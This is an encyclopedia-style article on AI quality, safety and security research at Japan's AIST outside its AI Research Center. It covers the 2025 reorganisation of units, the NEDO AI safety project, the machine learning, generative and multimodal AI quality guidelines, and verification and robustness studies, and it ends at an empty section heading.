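# AI quality, safety and security research at Japan's AIST outside its Artificial Intelligence Research Center

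## The research units and how they were reorganised

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is one of Japan's largest public research organisations. It does industrial research and development under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), including research on whether AI systems are reliable, safe and hard to attack. AIST has a dedicated AI unit, the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC), but much of the work on quality, safety and security takes place in other units, which cover digital platforms, robotics and cyber-physical security (the security of systems in which software senses and acts on the physical world). Several of these units changed their names or status on 1 April 2025, so the same line of work can appear under two or three unit names.

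AIST was formed in April 2001, when the government merged 15 research institutes of the former trade ministry with a training institute for metrology. AIST's *中長期計画* (2020), its multi-year plan for the period that ended in March 2025, traces its origins to a geological survey of 1882 and describes it as the core body for carrying out METI's policy on industrial technology. AIST had 3,082 full-time officers and employees at the start of the current planning period. Its *令和８年度計画* (2026), the annual plan for April 2026 to March 2027, sets a budget of 127.4 billion yen, of which 28.2 billion is income from commissioned research. AIST divides that budget by broad objective rather than by research unit, so it does not show the size of the units described here.

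All of these units belong to the Department of Information Technology and Human Factors, which combines computing with ergonomics, the study of how people and products fit together. The department's pamphlet, *情報・人間工学領域*, lists its fields as robotics and extended reality, AI, security, digital platforms, and the measurement of people's bodies and behaviour. The department also runs ABCI, an open computing infrastructure for AI research, and contributes to international standards, including those on data quality for AI safety.

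### What changed on 1 April 2025

The table compares two lists of the department's units, the earlier from AIST's recruitment notice *Information Technology and Human Factors* (2024) and the later from the pamphlet.

| Unit in 2024 | Unit after 1 April 2025 | Link between them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) | Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) | No change of name or status |
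| Human Informatics and Interaction Research Institute | Human Informatics and Interaction Research Institute | No change of name or status |
| Cyber Physical Security Research Center (CPSEC) | Cyber Physical Security Research Institute (CPSEC) | Same unit, new status |
| Digital Architecture Research Center (DigiARC) | Intelligent Platforms Research Institute (IPRI) | AIST names DigiARC as the former organisation |
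| Human Augmentation Research Center | Institute for human and social augmentation (人間社会拡張研究部門) | Probable successor, judging by name and field |
| Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems Research Center | Intelligent Systems Research Institute | Overlapping fields, succession unclear |
| CNRS-AIST Joint Robotics Laboratory | Absent from the pamphlet's list of units | Unclear |

AIRC stayed in the department and is now the only unit there with "center" in its name. The recruitment notice offered about 23 posts starting on 1 April 2025, the same day most of the units it advertised changed names.

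The lower rows of the table are less certain than the upper ones. In 2024 the Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems Research Center was recruiting for work on smart textiles and metal 3D printing at AIST's Hokuriku site. After the reorganisation, the augmentation institute has a base in Hokuriku, while the Intelligent Systems Research Institute covers robots, drones and automated driving. AIST may therefore have split the old center between the two institutes.

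AIST's internal rules distinguish research institutes from research centers. Under the April 2023 version of its organisation regulation, *国立研究開発法人産業技術総合研究所組織規程* (2015), an institute covers the whole path from basic research to practical use, while a center concentrates on bringing technology that AIST already owns into products and businesses. Under the 24 April 2025 version of the more detailed *組織規則* (2015), AIST closes a center after a limited term, but institutes have no such limit. Centers consist of research teams, and institutes consist of research groups.

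On paper, CPSEC and the former DigiARC gained a wider remit and became permanent, with no closing date. The wider remit probably changed little at CPSEC. In 2019, when the unit was still a center and the regulation made commercialisation its focus, its researchers were already winning prizes for papers on the mathematics of encryption and secure computation. Permanence looks like the more substantial gain.

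AIST's reasons for the change are harder to establish. In *Greetings from the Director*, Hajime Watanabe describes cyber-physical security as a young field in which new threats emerge as technology advances, and presents the institute as a way to continue the center's research. That is a reason to keep the unit going, and it is consistent with the rule on limited terms, which Watanabe does not mention. The timing suggests a wider reorganisation, since the government approved AIST's *第６期中長期計画* (2025), the multi-year plan for its new planning period, on 31 March 2025, the day before the units changed.

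In the same month, AIST set out a reorganisation of its top level in *令和７年度計画* (2025), its annual plan for the period's first year. It created a Research Strategy Headquarters and placed new "implementation research centers" under it, outside the departments, because it wanted research on social problems to cross the boundaries between fields. This does not explain why a security center inside one department became an institute. AIST may have wanted to keep the word "center" for units with a short, applied mission, but this is a guess, and AIRC kept the word too.

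### CPSEC, DigiARC and the move of AI quality work

CPSEC is the older of the two units most relevant here. AIST founded it on 1 November 2018, and Tsutomu Matsumoto led it until March 2025. Watanabe, previously the deputy director, then took over the new institute, which kept the CPSEC name. The unit's news list, AIST's *お知らせ一覧*, records one later structural change, when CPSEC gained an Autonomous System Security Research Group at AIST's Kansai center, near Osaka, on 1 April 2026. The list's terms follow the rules, with "team leaders" while CPSEC was a center and a "research group" once it became an institute.

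DigiARC came later. Its exact founding date is uncertain, but it existed by 25 June 2021, when AIST held an online symposium to mark its establishment. The programme, *デジタルアーキテクチャ研究センター設立記念シンポジウム* (2021), shows that the speakers included the center's director, Mitsuhiro Kishimoto, an official from METI, the head of a government-affiliated design center for digital architecture, and a manager from the telecoms company SoftBank. "Architecture" here means the overall design that lets many separate data systems work together. AIST's page *Digital Architecture Research Center* describes the center as a "control tower" for this design, the technology it needs and standardisation, and says it coordinates other research units. AI quality was one part of this much broader role.

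It is unclear what came before DigiARC. AIST's *組織図* (2015), an organisation chart of 1 April 2015, lists three institutes in the department (intelligent systems, human informatics and information technology) and two centers (human factors in cars and robot innovation). It lists no unit for security or digital architecture. The information technology institute is the closest match by subject, but this does not establish that DigiARC came from it. On the robotics side, the chart shows that an institute for intelligent systems existed in 2015. It was missing from the 2024 list and returned in 2025 with its Japanese name in a different form.

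The succession from DigiARC to IPRI is much firmer. AIST's *News List* (2025) has a single entry for that year, which announces IPRI's establishment on 1 April and gives DigiARC as the former organisation. IPRI has four research groups and a joint laboratory with SoftBank, as AIST's *Research Groups* sets out. Three of the groups work on distributed computing, geographic information and data platforms. The fourth, the Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group under Yusuke Kawamoto, holds the work on AI quality: guidelines for AI systems, methods for evaluating and managing their quality, and research on software for real-world systems whose behaviour is uncertain. ("Continuum computing" refers to computing spread from small devices near the user to large data centers.)

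This work started outside DigiARC. The first *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, a guide for developers on setting and reaching quality goals for products with machine-learned parts, was published on 30 June 2020 as a CPSEC technical report (CPSEC-TR-2020001). The English version of February 2021 also has only a CPSEC number. From the second edition, in 2021, the guideline has both CPSEC and DigiARC numbers, and in 2025 an IPRI number replaces the DigiARC one. AIST's web page for the guideline, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2020), lists CPSEC, DigiARC and AIRC as joint publishers, which fits the later editions better than the first.

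CPSEC's news list is consistent with a gradual handover. It includes the first edition, the second edition in July 2021 and the second English edition in February 2022, but no guideline on AI quality after that. This evidence is indirect, and report numbers show only which unit issued a document, not which researchers moved between units or when. Still, the evidence is enough to conclude that the guidelines began in the security unit and that the digital architecture unit and its successor came to share responsibility for them.

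IPRI's trustworthiness group now works on AI quality, and CPSEC works on security. The Intelligent Systems Research Institute covers robot safety, including care robots and safety standards for sensors. These responsibilities overlap, since AIRC also aims to guarantee the safety of AI, and large projects draw on several units.

### The AI safety enhancement project

The clearest example of the units working together is the project Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement, which ran from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. AIST carried it out on commission from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency that also paid for the work behind the first quality guideline. The principal investigator was Yutaka Oiwa.

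METI had drawn up the plan in January 2025 in *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発構想*. It argued that researchers had produced many individual attacks on AI systems and many individual defences, but no systematic way to evaluate or manage safety. Meanwhile, the European Union's AI Act and similar rules were making such evaluation compulsory. METI feared that Japanese products would become less competitive if Japan did not help develop common international rules.

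The money came from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The Cabinet Office transferred it to METI, METI passed it to NEDO as a grant, and NEDO chose a lead organisation through an open call. The lead organisation could subcontract to universities and companies. METI's plan describes this route but doesn't include the amount.

The work fell into three parts:

- Basic technology for evaluating and managing safety, covering data, trained models and whole AI systems.
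- Methods for evaluating and building safe AI products in the "living area", meaning AI that people meet in daily life and that can affect their bodies, property or privacy.
- Safety guidelines, explanatory material for companies, and international standards.

IPRI was responsible for all of the guideline and standards work and for part of the basic technology and daily-life work, according to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement*. Its trustworthiness, geographic information and data platform groups took part. Its partners inside AIST were AIRC, CPSEC and the Intelligent Systems Research Institute. They presumably did the rest of the basic technology and daily-life work, though AIST does not say how they divided it.

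One AIST unit was responsible for the guidelines, and the company Citadel AI was a joint contractor for the guidelines and standards. At least four AIST units did the research in the other two parts, with the University of Tokyo, the University of the Ryukyus, Nagoya University and Tokyo University of Science as subcontractors.

METI set modest targets for a project of this breadth because the work had to be done in about eleven months. For the basic technology, it expected outline designs, prototype evaluation tools, a list of requirements for benchmark datasets and some trial evaluations. For daily-life AI, it expected trials on five products or services and a check of the technology at one real site. The guideline work had the most definite deliverable, a published and revised safety guideline. The project's results came out in May 2026.

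In its plan for fiscal 2026, AIST commits to publishing a safety guideline for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also commits to publishing a collection of cases on making generative AI safer when it is multimodal, meaning that it handles images or sound as well as text. AIST draws on a further grant, from the government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, for industrial uses of both. It lists this grant among its own resources, which suggests that the money reaches it more directly than the NEDO commission did. The plan gives no separate figure for AI safety and does not assign the work to a unit, but judging by who wrote the earlier guidelines, IPRI will probably do it.

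### The partnership with the Japan AI Safety Institute

AIST's AI safety work also contributes to the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the government's coordinating body for AI safety. Japan set it up after Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when several countries were founding similar institutes. J-AISI works with partner organisations that do their own research. Its September 2025 catalogue, *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介*, lists 20 activities by five of these partners: AIST, the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the communications institute NICT and the information technology agency IPA.

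Three of the 20 activities are AIST's, and their titles nearly match those of the three parts of the NEDO project. The activity on guidelines and standards ties AIST most closely to J-AISI's own work. In it, AIST develops a new guideline for generative AI, extends the existing one for conventional AI, and maps both onto international standards and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. AIST also runs a forum, the AI Quality Management Initiative, through which it supports J-AISI's working group on trials in business. METI had planned for this connection. The project was to write its explanatory material for companies together with that working group and give its results on standards to J-AISI.

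Oiwa takes part in the partnership as leader of the NEDO project. J-AISI's catalogue lists AIST as the body responsible for all three entries and names no individuals, so it does not show that Oiwa holds a post at J-AISI. It is also unclear whether the partnership shaped the project or the project shaped the partnership. AIST registered the three entries in August 2024, five months before METI published its plan, but revised their text in May 2025, a month after the project began.

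## Guidelines and company cases on AI quality

AIST has published three guidelines on AI quality for companies that develop or buy AI systems. The first (2020) covers conventional machine learning, the second (2025) generative AI and the third (2026) multimodal AI. One committee prepared all three, and they share a method. AIST and its partners have also collected cases from companies, which give some idea of how firms manage AI quality.

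### Who writes the guidelines

AIST set up the committee in 2018 with quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies. It has met almost weekly since, according to *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026), a talk by Yutaka Oiwa, IPRI's deputy director and leader of the NEDO safety project.

AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), the multimodal guideline, lists the most recent participants. The committee had 23 members in fiscal 2025. Five were from AIST, and most of the others came from manufacturers and technology companies, including Toyota, Honda, Denso, Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC. A task force of 25, including 11 members from AIST and one from J-AISI, worked on the details. AIST's real share is probably a little higher, because company staff who work part-time at AIST are listed under their employers' names.

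So most of the people who write the guidelines would also have to follow them. That should keep the advice practical, but it means the committee sees quality mainly from the developer's side. Neither list includes a consumer group. The members contribute as individual engineers, so Toyota's presence on the list does not mean the company endorses the text.

The guidelines have no legal force. A company decides whether to adopt one, and the requirements marked "normative" apply only if it does.

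### The shared method

Engineers write a specification for conventional software and test the program against it. This works less well for machine learning, because companies often use it for tasks nobody can specify in full. A developer can't write down every arrangement of pixels that counts as a cracked wall, for example. The guidelines therefore work backwards from the quality that users need.

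Developers first define the *quality in use*, which is what the whole system must deliver to its users. They then work out what the machine-learned component has to achieve for the system to get there. This is the component's *external quality*, and the developers set target levels for it under five headings:

- risk avoidance, or keeping harmful errors acceptably rare
- AI performance, or how well the component does its task on average
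- fairness
- privacy
- AI security

How much each heading matters depends on what the system is used for. Risk avoidance matters most where an error could injure someone, while a product recommender might need little more than good average performance.

Developers can reach these targets only indirectly, by checking and improving *internal qualities*. They check whether they have analysed the problem thoroughly, whether the data are valid and cover the relevant situations evenly, whether the model is accurate and stable, and whether the ordinary software around it is reliable. They also plan how to maintain quality after launch. Which of these to improve first depends on how the system is used and the risks of that use. The checks continue throughout the system's life because its inputs may change.

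The method rests on the premise that improving internal quality improves external quality. Better data coverage, for example, ought to reduce harmful errors, but the method has no formula for how much. A company that has checked every internal quality still has to test whether the component meets its external targets.

### What each guideline added

The three guidelines differ mainly in what developers can still match to a specification. Oiwa's *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤* (2026), another talk from May, traces this change.

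The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* of 2020 focuses on data. Developers design the training and test data from the specification, because the inside of a trained model does not resemble a specification. If a vehicle must detect pedestrians at night, for example, both datasets need enough night scenes. Each product needs its own tests, but developers can share the tools. AIST revised the guideline about once a year until the fourth edition of December 2023. That edition was still the latest listed in *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026), AIST's notice for its training course.

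This approach doesn't work when a company buys a large language model, because the supplier did not choose the training data to fit that company's specification. The buyer usually can't inspect the model either. AIST's *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), the generative AI guideline, therefore moves much of the quality work into the software around the model, where developers build "guardrails" that follow the specification. Oiwa considers this the realistic option because there are few reliable ways to stop a language model that misbehaves.

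The multimodal guideline summarises the approach to bought-in models. The surrounding software constructs the prompt, retrieves documents for the model from chosen sources, and filters the output before anyone sees it. The company runs its own acceptance tests and tracks versions of the model and the surrounding software together. When either changes, it repeats the tests and keeps a way to return to the old version. It also stores enough information to reproduce a result, including the prompt version, the sources retrieved and the filter's decision. These measures let the company improve a system whose model it cannot change, but the company still depends on the supplier to disclose known failures and announce updates.

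The multimodal guideline mainly covers systems that produce text from text and still images. Its main addition is a scale for how well a system links words to what an image shows, an ability that the translated project announcement calls "cross-modal coreference".

| Level | What the system must get right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which objects are present, and of what kind | The text mentions a bicycle, but the image shows a car |
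| 2 | Which property belongs to which object | The text describes a "red house" when the car is red and the house is white |
| 3 | How objects relate to each other or to the frame | The text puts a desk on the wrong side of a man |
| 4 | What the scene means | The text describes a festival as a riot |

Developers should choose the lowest level that is enough for the job, and use level 4 only where they can't avoid abstract judgement. The levels apply only to things that both words and images can express, such as objects, colours and positions. A photograph can't show where a fabric was made, so developers should not mark a system down for failing to identify it, and they test such matters separately.

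The purpose of the levels is less clear. In the guideline's chapter on evaluation, the final verdict depends on how well the system links text and image, with safety, fairness and the other external qualities as further considerations. In Oiwa's May talk, the five external qualities decide whether a system passes, and the levels help developers find the source of a failure. A system could describe every image correctly and still treat some groups unfairly, so Oiwa's version is safer for a company to follow.

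The guideline excludes AI agents and any system that acts repeatedly on its own or changes something outside itself. It also leaves attacks specific to multimodal AI to the next edition, even though AI security is one of the five external qualities. A company can therefore set a security target under the guideline, but the guideline gives no method for reaching it.

### An example: the infrastructure inspection assistant

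The appendix of the multimodal guideline contains three fictional cases: writing product descriptions, inspecting infrastructure and moderating social media. The inspection case best shows how the required level depends on the user.

The assistant receives images of bridges, tunnels and similar structures, along with drawings and earlier inspection records. It writes text that describes signs of deterioration and gives information that could help with repair decisions. An inspector checks and corrects the text, and a person always makes the final decision.

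The developers first have to decide who the user is, because that determines which levels the assistant needs. A new inspector mainly needs help to avoid missing typical damage and to write consistent records, which calls for levels 1 and 2. A chief engineer wants to know how several findings fit together and how damage is progressing, which calls for levels 2 and 3, plus a little of level 4 when the assistant suggests which repairs are most urgent. If the developers skip this step, they may build something too cumbersome for the new inspector or too limited for the engineer.

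The case does not apply the levels quite consistently. The new inspector's version has to report where the damage is, which the guideline treats as a property of the damage (level 2). But the guideline's definition of level 3 includes where something appears in the image. A company would have to decide which level applies before writing its tests.

In the data for the new inspector's version, people label each sign of damage in the images with its name, position and size. The engineer's version also needs examples of combined damage, change over time and expert decisions on repair. To compare images from different years, the developers must record which parts of the structure correspond. They also mark whether the image supports each sentence of generated text.

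In the acceptance test, the new inspector's version must match the labels on what damage is present, where it is and what it is called. For the engineer's version, testers judge whether the wording fits the assistant's confidence, the suggested repairs are sensible and all the relevant evidence is presented. They also measure inspection time and how far different inspectors agree. Before launch, inspectors try the assistant so that the developers can see what it misses and when it raises false alarms.

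After launch, the operator records the images, the generated text and the inspector's final decision. The operator also re-evaluates the assistant periodically and whenever the division of work between people and the assistant changes.

Under the guideline, developers should express their criteria as numbers, but the case includes no pass marks. The company decides how many cracks the assistant may miss.

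The design also relies heavily on the person who makes the final decision. In another part of the NEDO project, AIST and the University of the Ryukyus studied what should happen when an AI system and a doctor disagree about a medical image. They found that people with the final say may misjudge how accurate the AI is, and that this can affect how they use it, according to PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), a translation of the project's joint announcement. An inspector could also misjudge the AI's accuracy, and the acceptance test would catch this only if the developers also measured how often inspectors accept wrong text or reject correct text.

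### What the company cases show

The earliest case material is AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022). It contains a proposed process, spreadsheet forms for planning and recording quality management, and examples that follow the first guideline. AIST updated the guide or its forms four times between April and August 2022. The examples show that the guideline can be turned into a working procedure, but because all of them follow the guideline, they can't show whether the procedure leads to better products.

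Citadel AI's company interviews are broader. Its October interim report, *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発プロジェクト速報* (2025), covers 28 companies chosen as advanced users of generative AI. The interviewers asked about the common difficulty of turning an easily built demonstration into a reliable service. The exact final number of companies is unclear because AI News NQ Analysis' *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project* (2026), a summary of the published guide and case studies, gives it only as "over 20".

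Companies tended to succeed when senior management both took charge of AI governance and promoted AI use. They typically wrote internal rules, set up a team with clear responsibilities and built checks into normal work. At the games company Sega, for example, the people responsible answer any question from staff, partly to build trust.

Many companies had one small governance team for the whole firm. These teams could not test everything by hand and did not know how much testing was enough. Other teams didn't always read the rules. Citadel AI had also hoped to develop evaluation measures, but found that each use needed different ones and that general measures were hard to create. It decided to build its own AI agent and publish the whole development process as an example. The final results include a chatbot that helps foreign residents and others with administrative procedures and shows the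 sources of its answers.

These interviews are good evidence of the difficulties that capable companies run into, but weak evidence of what causes success. Citadel AI selected firms that were already doing well and describes no comparison group, so less successful firms may have had the same rules and teams. Citadel AI also sells software for AI governance and testing, which gives it a commercial interest in the finding that manual testing is impractical, though the finding may still be right.

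The third collection, *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), comes from AIST's company forum, the AI Quality Management Initiative (AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ). It covers the evaluation of generative AI, risk analysis and staff training. It is not fully independent of the interviews, because Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI, who wrote its chapter on evaluation, also presented a preliminary version of the interview-based guide in September 2025. Any agreement between the two collections on how to evaluate generative AI is therefore partly due to their shared author.

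Another working group at the forum deals with agreements between companies. Its *AI 品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026) includes a requirements sheet that a buyer and a supplier can use to agree on the quality the AI must have. The sheet could help with the bought-in models discussed above, if the buyer has enough bargaining power to get the supplier to fill it in.

To find out whether a guideline improves quality, researchers would need to compare failures, delays or complaints in similar projects with and without it. AIST, Citadel AI and the forum do not describe any such comparison in connection with these collections, and the NEDO project did not set out to make one. PR Times describes the project's aim as a common foundation for later development, trials and standards, not as proof that any particular AI is ready for use.

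### Influence on rules and standards

The influence of AIST's quality guidelines is clearest in Japan. According to slides published by the Cabinet Office (2025), most of the specific advice in the government's *AI Guidelines for Business* cites them. AIST's voluntary advice therefore also reaches companies that have not read the originals, though the citations do not show that these companies follow it.

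AIST also teaches the method in a course for people who plan, order, develop or test AI systems, the jobs where the guidelines would apply. The seventh course was due to start in June 2026. Each course takes a little over 20 people, so the total so far is probably fewer than 200.

METI wanted the NEDO project to work towards standards at ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, but the project's documented results in this area are mostly groundwork. AIST mapped the existing AI safety standards of ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE and the European standards bodies. Corpy & Co., another company in the project, developed a procedure for testing generative AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, and tried it on a customer support system. This work helps companies apply an existing standard, but it is not evidence that AIST changed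 the content of one.

### Can guidelines keep up?

Perhaps the most serious objection to the guidelines is that they come too late, which Oiwa illustrates with a timeline. Conventional software and its risks developed together for about 30 years before an international safety standard appeared in 2000. Deep learning took off in 2012, its risks became visible around 2019 in areas such as automated driving, and a technical report on AI and functional safety (TR 5469) followed in about 2024. Large language models took off around 2022 and their risks were visible within a year or two, but Oiwa's timeline has only question marks for the date of a standard.

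AIST published its first guideline eight years after the rise of deep learning, and took less time with its generative AI guideline, which came three years after the rise of large language models. But it started later relative to the risks. It began working on machine learning quality in 2016, about three years before the risks appeared by Oiwa's dating, and published a year after they appeared. It began working on generative AI in 2023, when the risks were already emerging, and published one or two years later.

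In September 2025, Sugiyama's *生成AI活用の実践解説 (速報版)* (2025) already described Japanese business services built on agents. The multimodal guideline that AIST published six months later excludes agents.

In its medium-term AI risk outlook for 2026 (*中期的AIリスク展望 2026*), AIST tries to anticipate the risks of the next five to ten years and derives a 15-item research agenda from them. Oiwa describes the outlook as the long-range part of a wider plan that also includes work on the safety of multimodal AI and agents, and work with companies on tests for particular applications.

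Several items on the agenda address weaknesses in the guidelines' method. One is to find ways of generalising beyond lists of foreseen scenarios, since the method relies on developers listing failures in advance. Others are to make unstated assumptions explicit and to make laws and other rules machine-readable. The agenda also includes AI that recognises the limits of its judgement and defers to someone else, as the inspection assistant would need to do with an unfamiliar kind of damage.

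Other items concern cultural and regional differences, the combination of technical measures with organisational and social ones, and sudden changes in technology. Oiwa wants researchers to prepare for whatever replaces the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and for many separate agents interfering with one another. AIST compared its framework with one from MIT and plans to revise the outlook after discussions with researchers in Japan and abroad, including groups in Cambridge and Edinburgh.

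The outlook could help AIST start earlier, as it did with machine learning in 2016. For now it is a list of research questions, so a company deploying agents today can't test anything against it.

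## Theory, experiments and robot safety work

The quality guidelines list which properties of a model and its data developers should check, but often don't specify how to check them. IPRI's trustworthiness group studies methods for these checks. According to AIST's *Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group*, they include Qunomon, an open toolset for AI quality, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification.

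### Verifying programs that run statistical tests

The group's leader, Yusuke Kawamoto, has spent several years on programs that run statistical tests. Researchers use such tests to decide whether a difference is real or could easily be a fluke. A one-sample t-test, for example, checks whether the mean of a population differs from a chosen value μ₀. The analyst takes n measurements and calculates

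t = (sample mean − μ₀) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the sample. The p-value is the probability of getting a t further from zero than this one if the population mean really were μ₀. If it is small, usually below 0.05, the analyst concludes that the mean is different. The calculation assumes that the population follows a normal distribution, but a program will return a p-value whether or not it does.

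*Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) presents a logic that makes such assumptions explicit. Each statement in the logic means that if a precondition holds before a program runs, a postcondition holds afterwards. For a statistical test, the precondition includes the test's requirements, and the postcondition is a "statistical belief" in the hypothesis, with a p-value attached. Holding this belief means knowing that at least one of three things is true: the hypothesis is correct, the sample happened to be unrepresentative, or the population does not meet the test's requirements.

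The logic is sound, meaning that every statement its rules can derive is true in the underlying mathematical model of testing. It is also relatively complete, meaning that the rules can derive every true statement about a program, provided that the user can already answer the purely logical questions that arise in the derivation.

Soundness depends on how the model defines a combined p-value. In the paper's main example, analysts compare drug 1 with drugs 2 and 3. If they want to show that drug 1 differs from at least one of the others, either comparison could produce a false positive, so the combined p-value can be as high as the sum of the two. If they want to show that it differs from both, the logic gives a combined p-value no higher than the smaller one. But if drug 1 is much better than drug 2 and identical to drug 3, the comparison with drug 2 gives a tiny p-value, so the combined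 p-value is tiny even though the claim is false. The bound makes sense as a measure of how surprising the results would be if all three drugs were the same. To show that drug 1 differs from both, statisticians normally use the larger p-value.

Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga (2024) turned the logic into *StatWhy*, a tool for checking programs written in OCaml. The programmer writes the requirements and the intended conclusion next to the code. StatWhy derives the conditions that must hold for the code to match this specification and passes them to automatic provers. It rejects a t-test whose only stated requirement is that the data come from a normal population. The programmer must also state that nobody has run an earlier test in the same analysis and that the true mean could lie on either side of μ₀. An analyst who already knows that the mean can't be lower than μ₀ should use a one-sided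 test.

StatWhy also records every test in the program, which lets it catch one form of "p-hacking". In one example, a program runs two tests and reports only the lower p-value. StatWhy rejects that result but accepts the sum of the two p-values as an upper limit. Checking a comparison of seven groups took at most about 16 seconds on a laptop.

*Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) extended the approach to Python and to meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies. Its example uses a standard technique, Fisher's method, to combine p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from three studies of a medicine's possible harm. The program runs normally and would return about 0.115, but verification fails because the analyst has not stated that the studies are free of publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. The analyst can add that statement, but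 the tool cannot check whether unpublished studies exist.

Analysts therefore still have to judge whether the population meets the requirements and describe their prior knowledge and intentions honestly. They also have to trust the library functions that calculate the p-values, because the tools check how a program uses those functions, not how they work inside. The tools accept a false assumption if the analyst writes it down. They are good at exposing forgotten assumptions, a common kind of mistake, but the StatWhy evaluation measured speed, not whether analysts make fewer errors.

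Kawamoto and colleagues see the logic as a first step towards verifying data-driven AI as well as empirical science. It could already help check the statistics behind a claim that one AI model outperforms another, but it can't prove anything about how either model behaves.

### Experiments on trained models

Research on the models themselves relies more on experiments. AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2024) collects results from an earlier NEDO project (fiscal 2019 to 2023). AIRC contributed chapters on visualising models and varying training data. Two of the experiments below are by Shin Nakajima of the National Institute of Informatics, now also a guest researcher in Kawamoto's group, and one is by Yoshinao Isobe of CPSEC.

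Nakajima first studied whether a bug in the training program leaves a trace in the trained model. The experiment compared models trained by a program believed to be correct with models trained by a version with inserted bugs. With enough neurons, both had similar accuracy on the test data, so an accuracy test would have missed the bugs. On corrupted data, though, the models from the buggy program had lower confidence in the right answer.

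Nakajima then measured the models' "neuron coverage", the share of neurons in a layer whose output exceeds a threshold. On corrupted data, its standard deviation divided by its mean was 0.0876 for the correct program and 0.2183 for the buggy one. The difference is clear, but a developer with an unknown bug has no correct version to compare with. To detect bugs from this ratio, developers would need to know what value is normal for their kind of model.

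For the second experiment, Nakajima ranked the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by the neuron coverage they produced. Nakajima then took five overlapping sets of 40,000 images from different parts of the ranking, and five more by doing the same within each digit class. Nakajima trained a model on each set and tested all ten models on normal images and on images with alterations such as noise, missing patches, added frames or rotation.

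Accuracy was about 96% for every model and varied by less than one percentage point. Robustness, measured by how much the alterations changed the model's confidence in the right answer, varied by about 10%. This is useful evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Training on the middle of the ranking and leaving out both extremes generally worked well, but doing so as a rule carries some risk because the extremes may include rare cases that matter.

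Isobe tested stability in another way, by slightly changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Earlier research had found that models that tolerate such changes tend to do well on new data. The method also works for data where changing the input makes little sense, such as a table of city names.

Isobe trained eight digit classifiers with different settings and tested them on 5,000 images under 1,215 random changes to their roughly 122,000 weights. Isobe then searched for especially harmful changes and used the results to calculate upper limits, with 90% confidence, on the error rate for new images. The limits were informative because they were only about one to two percentage points above the measured error.

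In one classifier, random changes to the weights raised the average error only when weights could change by up to 100% of their size. A deliberate search found harmful changes when the limit was 1%. Random testing alone would have made this classifier look far more stable than it was.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. To lower this limit to one in a million, developers would need about three million trials without a failure.

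Isobe's calculation has the same form. The 1,215 random changes support a limit of 1% but no lower, because the limit has to hold for all 5,000 images at once.

These limits apply only to inputs like those tested. A thousand deliveries along a dry corridor give no limit for a wet street, and 1,000 nearly identical frames from one video are not 1,000 independent trials. Participants at an AIST workshop in August 2026 similarly wrote in *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), their report on AI that acts in the physical world, that tests cover particular cases and developers don't know what happens between them. The participants suggested dividing situations into types, estimating how common each type is and then testing, with trial users to add variety.

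Isobe's survey in the technical report describes tools that prove that no change below a certain size can alter how a network classifies a given image. The earliest exact tool handled networks of a few hundred neurons, and a later one handled about 100,000, which was still small compared with many practical models. Each proof also covers only one image and slight variations of it.

### Newer results from the NEDO project

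The AI safety project of 2025–26 worked on larger and less predictable systems. In a May 2026 talk, Oiwa listed several of the project's technical results but gave no measurements of how well they perform. The list also doesn't show which units produced the results, so some may not be IPRI's.

One result is a technique for selective forgetting, which removes the influence of chosen training data so that a model stops repeating false information. Developers could get the same effect by retraining the model without those data, but this is expensive for a large model. A good test would compare the treated model with one trained without the data. Asking the treated model a few questions would give weaker evidence, because the false information might come back when someone words the question differently.

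Another result estimates how far users can trust a system's output on large spatial datasets. If such estimates are accurate, answers marked as 90% certain should be right about 90% of the time. This is hard to check with spatial data because neighbouring places tend to be alike. A thousand measurements from one city may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones, and a calculation that treats them as independent would then give too narrow a margin of error.

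The project also evaluated the safety of aligning language models by making them follow stated rules. Such rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. Testing whether a model obeys its rules would not reveal harm that the rules allow, so evaluators need a separate standard of what counts as safe.

Work by other teams included a set of background images that detectors misclassify as people and a database of harmful molecules for checking AI used in the life sciences.

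### Why learned controllers are hard to certify

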